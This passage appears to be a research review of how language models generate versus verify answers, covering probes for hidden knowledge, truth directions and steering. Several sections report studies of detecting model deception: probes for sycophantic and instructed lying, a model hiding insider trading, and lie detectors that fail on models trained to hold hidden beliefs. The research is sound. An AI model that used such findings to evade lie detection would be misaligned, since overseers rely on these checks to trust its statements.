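In a later paper, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, showed that a perfectly rational agent would have the same mismatch. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every possible answer to a question is either valid or invalid. The agent isn't sure which are valid, so it assigns a probability to each complete list of valid answers.
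2. To verify an answer, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the lists that include it.
3. To generate an answer, the agent draws a list according to those probabilities and picks an answer from it. It never picks an answer that is not on the list, but it may pick some valid answers far more often than others.
4. The probabilities of generating each answer must add up to 1, while the probabilities that each is valid need not. Several answers can all be almost certainly valid, but they have to share the chance of being said.

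An agent with one set of beliefs can therefore be sure that an answer is valid and hardly ever give it. To find out how the two probabilities are related, Rodriguez and colleagues also consider what happens when someone asks the agent for an *incorrect* answer. It then draws a list in the same way and picks something that is not on it. For any one answer, let

- V be the verifier's probability that the answer is valid,
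- G be the probability of giving it when asked for a correct answer, and
- W be the probability of giving it when asked for an incorrect answer.

The theorem is that, whenever V is strictly between 0 and 1,

V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × r.

The left side is the verifier's odds that the answer is valid, and r is a residual. To prove the theorem, let a be the average chance that the agent picks this answer when asked for a correct answer, given that it is on the list the agent has drawn. Let b be the average chance that the agent picks it when asked for an incorrect one, given that it is not on the list. The agent can give the answer as correct only if it is on the list, so G = V × a. Similarly, W = (1 − V) × b. Dividing the first equation by the second gives G / W = V / (1 − V) × a / b, and multiplying both sides by b / a gives the theorem, with r = b / a.

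One of the paper's examples is a request to name a noble gas. Helium is a familiar one, while oganesson is a synthetic element that few people would think of. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Answer | Asked for a noble gas (G) | Asked for something that is not one (W) | G / W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.40 | 0.004 | 100 |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 |

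If r is 1, the odds are 100 to 1 for both answers, so the verifier assigns each a 99% probability of being correct. But the generator is 400 times as likely to produce helium as the other answer. Dividing by W removes the effect of how common an answer is, so the paper calls G / W, or its logarithm, a *frequency-corrected* score.

This changes what we can infer from a low generation probability. It is compatible with a single store of information, but an account that gives each fact only one memory strength would need a second quantity for how readily the model says each answer.

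Experiments can't refute the theorem, because it follows from the definitions, but they can test the claim that r is close to 1. Taken literally, that claim is implausible. In the example, an agent that believed helium was not a noble gas would have to name helium about 40% of the time when asked for a wrong answer, even though almost any other answer would also be wrong. The method still works if r is the same for every answer to a question, because r then multiplies all the odds by the same amount and leaves the ranking and the correlation unchanged.

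The correction fails if r varies between answers. For instance, an agent might pick right answers because they are familiar and wrong ones because they are near misses, such as nitrogen. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that an answer's frequency has the same influence in both cases, and acknowledge that this assumption is hard to check.

### Testing the correction

Rodriguez and colleagues estimated W by asking models for incorrect answers. As a cheaper substitute, they also used the probability of the answer's text without any question before it. Their three tasks were following detailed instructions, such as writing an email with ten placeholders, completing Python functions, and naming members of categories. The models scored a fixed set of right and wrong responses, many of them written by other models. These are the correlations between generator and verifier scores before any training:

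| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected by asking for wrong answers | Corrected by the text's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (Gemma-2-9b) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Python (Gemma-4-31b) | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Categories (Gemma-2-9b) | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Frequency therefore caused some of the apparent disagreement. The theorem's correction helped on every task, but the substitute worked much better on instructions. The paper states that both corrections improve the correlation everywhere, but its own figures show that the substitute lowered it for Python.

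They then built the correction into a training method called FLORA, which works in the opposite direction from RankAlign. It takes two responses to the same question and trains the generator's corrected score to rank them as the verifier does. Where labels are available, it drops pairs that the verifier ranks wrongly and also trains the model on correct responses and verdicts. All correlations in the table use corrected scores. The starting values come from a separate set of results, so the first one differs from the 0.44 above.

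| Task and model | Before training | Best of three other training methods | FLORA, better of two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9b | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Python, Gemma-4-31b | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Python, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9b | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

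FLORA was clearly better than RankAlign in three of the six cases and about equal in the rest. For Python with Gemma-4, the chance that the generator's score ranked a correct program above a wrong one rose from 73% to 94%, and the verifier's accuracy rose from 71% to 88%. But better agreement did not always improve ranking. With Qwen on instructions, the version with the highest correlation was slightly worse than the untrained model at ranking right responses above wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues did not test whether the models' written answers improved.

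### What the remaining disagreement could mean

Even at a correlation of 0.76, a linear fit on one score explains only 58% of the variation in the other. Before training, the best corrected correlations were 0.5 or less, so a fit would explain at most 25%.

Most of the agreement between generator and verifier in the untrained models may come from both favoring right answers. On instructions, Gemma-2's verifier score and corrected generator score each ranked a right response above a wrong one about 78% of the time. If the scores follow bell curves and there are equal numbers of right and wrong responses, that accuracy alone would produce a correlation of about 0.23, even if the two scores' errors were unrelated. The measured correlation was 0.36. Across the six cases in the table, the same rough calculation gives an average of 0.26, while the measured average was 0.33.

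If generating and verifying use the same stored knowledge, a false belief should raise both scores for the same wrong answer, and their errors should overlap more than they do here. The low overlap seems to favour separate machinery, but measurement errors could hide a good deal of overlap. The generator's score for a whole program adds up the log-probabilities of every token, so it depends on length, layout and variable names as well as correctness. The correction may remove only part of the influence of these other factors. Developers also rarely train models to give wrong answers on request, so the estimate of W may be poor.

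FLORA's results show that training can reduce the mismatch between generating and verifying. For Python with Gemma-4, the trained model's accuracy in the two roles would account for a correlation of about 0.55 between its generation and verification scores, but the measured correlation was 0.76. Training had therefore made the scores agree on more than correctness. These results don't show that the two roles drew on a shared store before training.

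The remainder could also mean that the model has no single set of beliefs for the two roles to share. Rodriguez and colleagues say that language models are not rational agents of the kind in their proof. A model's verdict can change with the wording of a question, so there may be no single value of V to compare with G. The proof also treats every answer as either valid or invalid, which suits factual questions about noble gases better than requests to write emails.

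Most of these comparisons change the task as well as the role, since one prompt calls for an answer and the other for a "yes" or "no". *Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2026) kept the text the same. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of each token. They then gave the model the same poems after a reworded request for a poem, and again after a request to rate one. The model never gave a rating, so the experiment measured only how the request changed its predictions of the poem's words.

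Across four requests to write and three to rate, changing the role moved the probabilities 1.8 times as far as changing only the wording. In four other models of similar size, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2.1. The difference was largest at the start of a poem and shrank as the poem got longer. For Llama, the probabilities still correlated at about 0.97 to 0.98 when the role changed, compared with about 0.99 when it did not.

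A request to rate a poem also implies that someone else wrote it, and that alone could change which words the model expects. Marklová and colleagues say it is unclear how meaningful the difference is. The high correlations show that changing the role shifts the model's predictions only slightly. This gives little support to the idea that a separate mechanism takes over when a model reads a text to judge it.

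## Answers a model can rank first but never produces

A model may hold information that appears in neither the answers it writes nor the verdicts it states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such information by training a probe to recognise right answers from a model's hidden states. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every alternative even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts.

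### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks the possible answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) ÷ (all pairs).

If K is 1, the model has full knowledge of the fact according to that score. Different wordings of the right answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", all count as correct, and each must outrank every wrong answer for K to be 1. In principle, K is also an average over all wordings of the question, but the researchers used only one to limit computation.

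The researchers compared four scores. The simplest is the output probability, the chance that the model writes exactly a given answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. The second is the geometric mean of those probabilities, which keeps long answers from ranking low just because they are long. For the third, *P(True)*, the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability of "correct" as opposed to "incorrect". The fourth comes from a linear probe, which reads the hidden state at one layer after the model has processed both question and answer.

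The first three scores are *external*, because they use only the model's output probabilities, while the probe's score is *internal*. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score. No experiment can try every external score, so in practice the claim is that the probe beat these three.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

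| Candidate | Output probability | Mean per token | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

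Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and a method gets a pair right if it scores the right answer higher. Output probability gets three pairs right, because it ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. The mean per token gets two, because it puts "Volvo" just below "BMW Group". P(True) gets five, because it ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two. It also ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as right. The probe gets all eight pairs right.

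A K of 1 is less impressive than the term "full knowledge" suggests. The probe's highest score is 0.465, so with a cut-off of 0.5 for accepting an answer, it would reject all six. A much cruder rule, preferring any candidate that shares a word with the question, would also get all eight pairs right. The case for hidden knowledge therefore has to rest on the results over many questions.

### What the three models produced and recognised

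The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. These four relations have clear answers that are hard to guess. For each question, the model gave one answer by *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at each step, and another 1,000 by random sampling. In 64% of cases, the samples did not include the answer listed in the database, so the researchers added it by hand. A different language model then marked every answer as right or wrong.

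The probe had the highest average K for all three models on all four relations. Its relative advantage over the best external score, which was always P(True), averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had never written it. A stricter count gives 7.2%, or about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong. It includes only questions where no sample was right in any wording and the answer's output probability was below 1%. Luck can't explain this, because the figures in the paper's appendix imply more than 200 different candidates for a typical question about a spouse. The Volvo question is a milder case, since Gemma did write "Volvo" and missed only "Volvo Buses".

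The researchers also used the scores to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples. These are the averages for the three models:

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| A random sample | 13.3% |
| The most common sample | 22.0% |
| The highest output probability | 22.3% |
| The highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The highest probe score, with the right answer added by hand if missing | 32.0% |
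| A perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The increase from 23.7% to 32.0% shows how much accuracy the models lose by never writing certain answers. Nobody can get this gain in practice, because adding the right answer requires already knowing it. The probe also chose a wrong answer nearly half the time when at least one sample was right.

Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe's choices, going from 22.7% to 23.7%, while Llama rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. A large relative gap can come from poor external scores or from a good probe, so it doesn't measure how much useful knowledge one could recover. The comparison also leaves out P(True), so we can't tell whether choosing by the model's own verdicts would have worked just as well.

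### Two different gaps

The study shows one gap between producing an answer and explicitly judging it, and another between explicit judgment and what a probe can detect. The first gap, the difference between output probability and P(True), is a generation-verification gap in the usual sense. In Llama, it accounts for most of the gap between output probability and the probe.

Part of this first gap comes from the choice of candidates. The model wrote the wrong answers itself, so many have a high output probability, while a right answer that researchers have to add by hand almost always has a low one. Wording matters too, as it did with Rodriguez and colleagues' noble gases, because people rarely say "Volvo Buses" when they could say "Volvo".

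Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that when a model doesn't state the right answer, that answer is often still among its most probable tokens. For Llama-3-8B, the most probable token matched the right answer in 17.2% of questions on one dataset, while at least one of the five most probable tokens matched it in 57.9%. The researchers counted any token that shared three consecutive letters with the answer as a match, so the second figure probably includes many accidental matches.

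P(True) and the probe both rate an answer that the model has already read, so the second gap, between these two scores, is not a gap between generating and verifying. Having the model read the answer first also limits what the never-written answers can show. A model might connect "Volvo Buses" with its products without connecting the B58 with its maker, since models often learn a link in only one direction. The probe could then give the right answer a high score even if nothing in the model pointed to that answer before the researchers supplied it.

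In early experiments described in the paper's appendix, the probe worked about equally well on hidden states from a prompt that presented the answer as the model's own reply and from one that asked for a verdict. If the model had dedicated components for judging answers, we would expect correctness to be easier to read with the second prompt. The result modestly favours a store of information shared by generating and judging, although the paper gives no figures for it.

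### Did the training supply the knowledge?

The probe was trained on 2,000 questions, each with one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong, while P(True) used only a prompt. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from the labels rather than from information the model didn't express.

Gekhman and colleagues took several steps to limit this risk. They removed test questions from the training data, and for questions about marriages they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The probe is linear, so it can only weigh and add the numbers in the hidden state, and training it on half as many questions worked nearly as well. They also trained it mainly on questions the model could answer. Otherwise, most right answers would come from questions the model could answer and most wrong ones from questions it couldn't,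 and the probe might learn to detect familiar questions instead of correct answers. K further reduces this problem because it compares answers to the same question.

These steps make it very unlikely that the probe memorised the facts, but it could still have learned what right answers to these four kinds of question tend to look like. The right answers in training were the model's own greedy answers, kept only when they matched the database word for word. The wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common. The right answer in a training pair was therefore usually the more probable one and always had the database's wording, and the probe could have used either pattern as a shortcut.

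A preference for probable answers can't explain the most striking result, because an answer the model never wrote would rank near the bottom if the probe had learned only that preference. The wording of the answers might explain some of it. The right answers that the researchers added by hand came from the same database, so a probe that had learned to favour that database's style of naming people and companies would favour them too. The paper reports no test of this.

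Two controls would largely settle the matter. One is to train a classifier on the same labelled answers but show it only their text, or another model's hidden states. If it also ranked the never-generated answers first, the advantage would not come from the model's own hidden states. The other is to train the model itself on those labels, as the probe was, to say whether an answer is correct. If P(True) then caught up with the probe, the information would have been available to the output, and the untrained verdict would have used it badly. Adjusting the threshold for saying "correct" would not be enough, because K depends only on the order of the answers.

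### Later tests of the objection

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that a text-only classifier can beat a probe. The researchers asked small models to write the conclusions of logical arguments, then tried to predict which conclusions were right. For a 4-billion-weight model, a classifier that used ten visible features, such as length and format, ranked a right conclusion above a wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 82% for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Names of people and companies offer fewer such clues, but the experiment shows why *Inside-Out* needed the control.

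Villuri and colleagues also had models judge whether a given conclusion followed from its premises. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, although half of the conclusions were invalid. Yet the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time, and a probe did so 96% of the time. For the 8-billion-weight version, the figures were 98.0% and 98.9%. They conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores.

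That conclusion is too strong for factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues calculated P(True) from just the two answer options, so it ranks answers in the same order as the difference between the two scores. They had therefore already made this comparison, and the probe still ranked answers better. Logical arguments also put everything the model needs into the prompt, whereas a question about a bus requires it to retrieve a fact from its weights. Even within the new study, the second gap varied by task. When Qwen3-0.6B had to track an ant's position over two or three moves, the output scores ranked right positions above wrong ones 59% of the time, compared with 70% for the probe.

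Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) come closest to running the control with another model's hidden states in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. On factual questions, another model's hidden states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models. But the models succeeded and failed on the same questions about 80% of the time, so whether one model would succeed was a good predictor of whether another would. When they tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own states were better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%. They found no such advantage in mathematics.

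This suggests that a model's hidden states contain information specific to what that model can recall. The 5% figure is probably an overestimate, because on these questions any sign that the other model will succeed leads to the wrong prediction. The probes also never saw a candidate answer, so the experiment can't show whether another model's states would have ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

Another criticism is that the probes may detect recall rather than correctness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models use nearly identical internal pathways to produce true facts and false answers based on strong associations, and concluded that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something. The probe gave a low score to "BMW", which is a false answer of this kind. A probe that detected only recall would do badly on such cases, but one that detected a mixture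 of recall and correctness could produce both the successes in *Inside-Out* and the many wrong choices.

### Larger models

Follow-up work on larger models uses other measurements, so the 40% figure has not been tested directly above 9 billion weights. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and tested it with multiple-choice questions about things that appear only once in that data. The 7-billion-weight model chose the right option 54% of the time, while a probe separated correct from incorrect responses with a score of 84%. Guessing would score 25% on the four-option questions and presumably about 50% on the probe's task. Rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 100, the model scores 38 and the probe 69. For the 32-billion-weight model, the scores are 58 and 69, so the difference shrinks from about 30 points to 11.

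Ye and colleagues warn against comparing the two measures directly. A more basic difficulty is that a probe may detect that a response is wrong from the model's uncertainty, without any information about which answer is right. *Inside-Out* avoids this problem by ranking the candidate answers to each question.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear probe on a language model's hidden states, trained on a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the model's written answers did, especially less common statistics. It tested models of up to 70 billion weights. A probe trained without any labels for the statistic being estimated also beat the written answers, which makes it harder to argue that the labels supplied the values. But comparing a probe with written answers measures the two gaps together.

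Other researchers have brought out facts that a model doesn't state without using a probe. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded correct short answers, allowed no reasoning, and removed any test question about a fact that appeared in training. After training, models correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions that they had first answered wrongly and never got right in 128 samples. On one benchmark, the training raised the accuracy of three models by 13 to 16 points, while ordinary training on the right answers added at most three points. A 72-billion-weight model also improved, from 35% to 50%.

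However, the untrained models could produce most of these answers, though rarely. With 256 samples, they could usually produce the facts that Yang and colleagues had made easy to recall.

How often a model fails to produce an answer also depends on whether it may reason first. The prompt in *Inside-Out* asked for only the name, with no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B on the same four relations. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in up to 100 samples. Calderon and colleagues suggest that, in the right context, a model may be able to express knowledge that seems accessible only through its internals. In their tests, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages. Without reasoning, it could recall only 63% of the stored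 rare facts, compared with 85% of the stored popular ones.

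## Whether models carry one general signal of truth

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four kinds of question. If a model has a real internal verifier, the same signal should also separate right answers from wrong ones across geography, arithmetic and ethics, and the model should be able to use that signal while generating an answer. A model could meet either requirement without the other.

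Researchers mostly look for this signal as a *truth direction*, a direction in the space of hidden states along which true statements lie further than false ones. Each hidden state is a point in this space, which has thousands of dimensions. A linear probe's weights define a direction, and its score for a hidden state is the point's position along that direction.

The usual measure of success is the *AUROC*, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A score near 0 means the probe separates true statements from false ones but gives the false ones higher scores.

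### Early findings and the trouble with "not"

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) summarise the early research in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states, and Burns and colleagues did so without labels. Marks and Tegmark then found linear truth directions that worked across topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements, and Orgad and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that probes transferred poorly between tasks.

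Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negated sentences in 2024 with two directions instead of one. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for one with "not". In their account, truth shifts the hidden state by

t × G + t × p × P,

where G is a general truth direction and P is a direction whose meaning depends on the wording. A probe that learns only from ordinary sentences learns G + P. In negated sentences, true statements shift by G − P instead. If G and P are at right angles, the probe's score then separates true from false by an amount proportional to |G|² − |P|². When P is the stronger of the two, this is negative and the probe gets negated sentences backwards.

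Poulis and colleagues observed this in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. Their shares were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied. By the middle layers, G dominated and the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

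Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mainly capture whether a sentence is negated. But in these sentences, the formula's t × p term is +1 whenever the city and the country belong together, whether the sentence affirms or denies it. The early signal may therefore be something more specific, the association between Paris and France, and the model may compute the effect of "not" only later.

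Probes trained on both kinds of sentence can avoid the problem. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction to Qwen3-32B using statements about cities and Spanish translations, and their negations. The direction's AUROC on other plain statements was between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models, and fine-tuning did not lower it.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer much more widely, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. They used five kinds of statement:

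- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** a verdict on whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong.

They added two kinds of lie. For *sycophantic* lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a made-up biography of an expert who preferred a different answer. They counted switching to the expert's answer as a lie. For lying that the user expects, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They then counted a true statement as the lie, because the user expected a false one.

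Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it learned from. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four and on some earlier tests of deception, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. Yet one probe trained on all the data did about as well everywhere as the specialised ones.

Ying and colleagues conclude that both sides of the earlier dispute were partly right. In their view, a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work everywhere to those that work for only one subject, and a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them.

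The two failures have slightly different implications. Because the labels for expected lying are reversed, a probe that tracked literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that tracked honesty near 1. The actual score was 0.55, so the instruction to be dishonest seems to have disrupted the signal rather than reversed it.

In the sycophancy tests, the model may not have been lying. It switched its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident, much as a person might defer to an expert when unsure. If the expert persuaded the model, there was no lie for a truth probe to detect. Ying and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only cases in which the model's first answer was confident or, in a second version, correct. The results were similar.

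Probes trained on plain statements also work less well on sycophancy in chat models than in the versions trained only to predict text. For the 70-billion-weight Llama, their AUROC on sycophancy was 0.74 before the extra training that makes a chat assistant and 0.62 after it. Changing how a model responds to people can therefore make a supposedly general signal less general.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found a similar limit across 31 open models. When a prompt told the models to lie, lie detectors worked better on the more capable ones. But all the detectors that relied on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models that had been trained to hold hidden beliefs.

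### What a probe trained on everything finds

The joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a common signal than it seems. If the truth of geographical statements moves the hidden state along one axis, and the truth of ethical statements moves it along an unrelated axis, a probe that adds the two positions will work on both subjects. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of this kind.

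Success on other subjects by a probe trained on just one is better evidence of a general signal, because training only on definitions would not teach a probe a separate signal for ethics. By this test, plain statements on different subjects share a signal, but sycophantic lies share little of it.

To look for general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues erased directions one at a time:

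1. They trained a probe on all subjects together and removed its direction, so that every hidden state had the same position along it.
2. They trained a new probe on what was left. It could not use the erased direction, so it had to find another one. They repeated this several times.
3. After also erasing directions that only some subjects shared, they trained probes on one subject at a time.

The first five general directions all worked well across subjects. The first correctly classified 85% of logical statements and every case of a model hiding insider trading. Each direction from the third step was accurate on its own subject but close to chance on the others.

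They also used a second method, which erases everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. Probes trained afterwards on another kind still worked perfectly on that kind. These probes transferred to some of the remaining kinds and failed on others, depending on what the researchers had erased. Different kinds of truth therefore seem to share different parts of the signal.

The specific directions might still come from quirks of the data. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements and made the false ones by altering true ones, so the wording could reveal that some are false. A clue that appears in only one set of statements would produce a direction that works only on that set. Ying and colleagues acknowledged this risk and filtered the statements by hand.

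Their most striking number concerns the similarity between probes. The ordinary measure, *cosine similarity*, depends on the angle between two directions. It accounted for 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred (an R² of 0.56). Its weakness is that a hidden state in this model has 8,192 numbers, but the data vary along fewer than 100 directions, so differences that have no effect on the scores can swamp the comparison. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

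similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ records how the numbers in the test data vary together. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation.

However, the formula is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. One of those probes was trained on the same subject as the test statements and is almost always right about it, so a probe that agrees with it will almost always be right too. An R² of 0.98 is close to what the definitions guarantee, so it describes the pattern of transfer without explaining it.

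In the comparison, ordinary cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs of subjects, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. This corrects an earlier inference by showing that two truth directions can carry the same information even when their cosine similarity is near zero.

### Harder statements and direct questions

All five kinds of truth in that study involve short statements that require little reasoning. Poulis and colleagues instead kept the subject fixed and made the statements harder. In Llama-3.1-8B, truth was readable from early or middle layers for simple facts about cities, but only from later layers for arithmetic and for counting how many cities on a list are in a given country.

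Probes also transferred badly from easy statements to hard ones. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So the hidden states contained some information about the longer lists that the first probe could not detect. The two signals may differ because the model can check whether two cities are both in the country without counting.

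In arithmetic, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. This failure is harder to interpret, because under one prompt even a probe trained on equations with three operations reached only 0.59. The probes read the hidden state immediately after the equation, before the model could write any steps, so the model may not have known whether the equation was right. If so, the probes would have scored poorly even if the model had a general signal of truth.

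Poulis and colleagues also compared reading a statement with judging it. The model saw either the statement alone or the question "Is the following correct?" followed by the statement. For simple facts, the truth directions in these two conditions were nearly at right angles. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions.

The angles are weak evidence of a separate mechanism for verifying, because they come from ordinary cosine similarity, which can be misleading. How well probes transfer is a better guide. Probes trained on bare statements became somewhat worse at arithmetic when the question was present, and much worse at simple facts in certain layers. So the question does change how the model represents truth, but the old probes still work in some cases.

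Asking the question also made some signals more alike. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly to simple facts without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. One explanation is that the probe detects the "yes" or "no" the model is about to answer. This would fit the two-readouts interpretation, since different kinds of stored or computed information would end in the same form just before the output.

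### Information that a model encodes and information that it uses

A model *encodes* information if someone can read it from the hidden states, and *uses* it if changing that information changes what the model does. Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe showed how much encoding and use can differ. Researchers usually test whether a model uses a truth direction by *steering*, which means adding the direction to the hidden states while the model runs.

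Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, pairing each right answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specific directions raised the logarithm of the ratio between the right and wrong answers' probabilities by 0.05 on average, which made the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which made the right answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one.

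These effects are small, and they were largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. Steering hardly helped when the model favoured the wrong one. The result shows that a direction can identify true statements in many subjects without making the model's answers more accurate. It doesn't show that specific directions are generally useful and general ones are not, because the test was purely factual, which suits directions learned from facts, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

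In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched more thoroughly for a useful direction. They trained a model with only 3 million weights to solve a puzzle by combining six given numbers to reach a target, going back whenever a path fails. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, while 10 × 50 − 75 works. A program can check every position, so the researchers knew at each step whether the target was still reachable.

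By the end of the model's working, probes predicted whether its final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. Steering hardly helped. Nwadike and colleagues tried the probes' directions, the average difference between right and wrong cases, and directions they had optimised to make right answers more likely. When they steered attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers. The table shows two settings that reached 5 and one that did more harm than good:

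| Direction | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 5 | 4 |
| Optimised for right answers | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, at all 22 attention heads | 3 | 7 |

Steering more often changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

This is good evidence that a readable signal need not be a way to improve reasoning, but weaker evidence that the model ignores the signal. If a model had an internal verifier, forcing its reading to "correct" would change the model's assessment of its answer, which should not be expected to improve the answer itself. But it should make the model less likely to go back and try something else. Steering did change how often the model went back, but not in a consistent way that improved its reasoning.

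Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra option to decline. GPT-4o's confidence, measured earlier without that option, was a much better predictor of when it would decline than the question's difficulty was. The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence, which made it answer more often without making it know more. The share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, and its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59% to 54%.

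The size of the effect makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Kumaran and colleagues found the steering direction by comparing questions where the model clearly preferred answering to declining with questions where that preference was weak. The direction may therefore partly represent the choice to decline, and if so, it is unsurprising that steering along it changes that choice. The earlier result with GPT-4o avoids this circularity but shows only a correlation. Together, the two results make it likely that models use some internal estimate of confidence in their answers, which is different from a general signal of truth.

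### Checking answers in the middle of reasoning

Reasoning models provide a more natural test, because they often reach an answer, recheck it and continue. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the models' reasoning wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt. Another language model extracted the answer from each part and marked it right or wrong. The researchers then trained a small probe to predict that mark from the reasoning model's hidden state at the end of the part.

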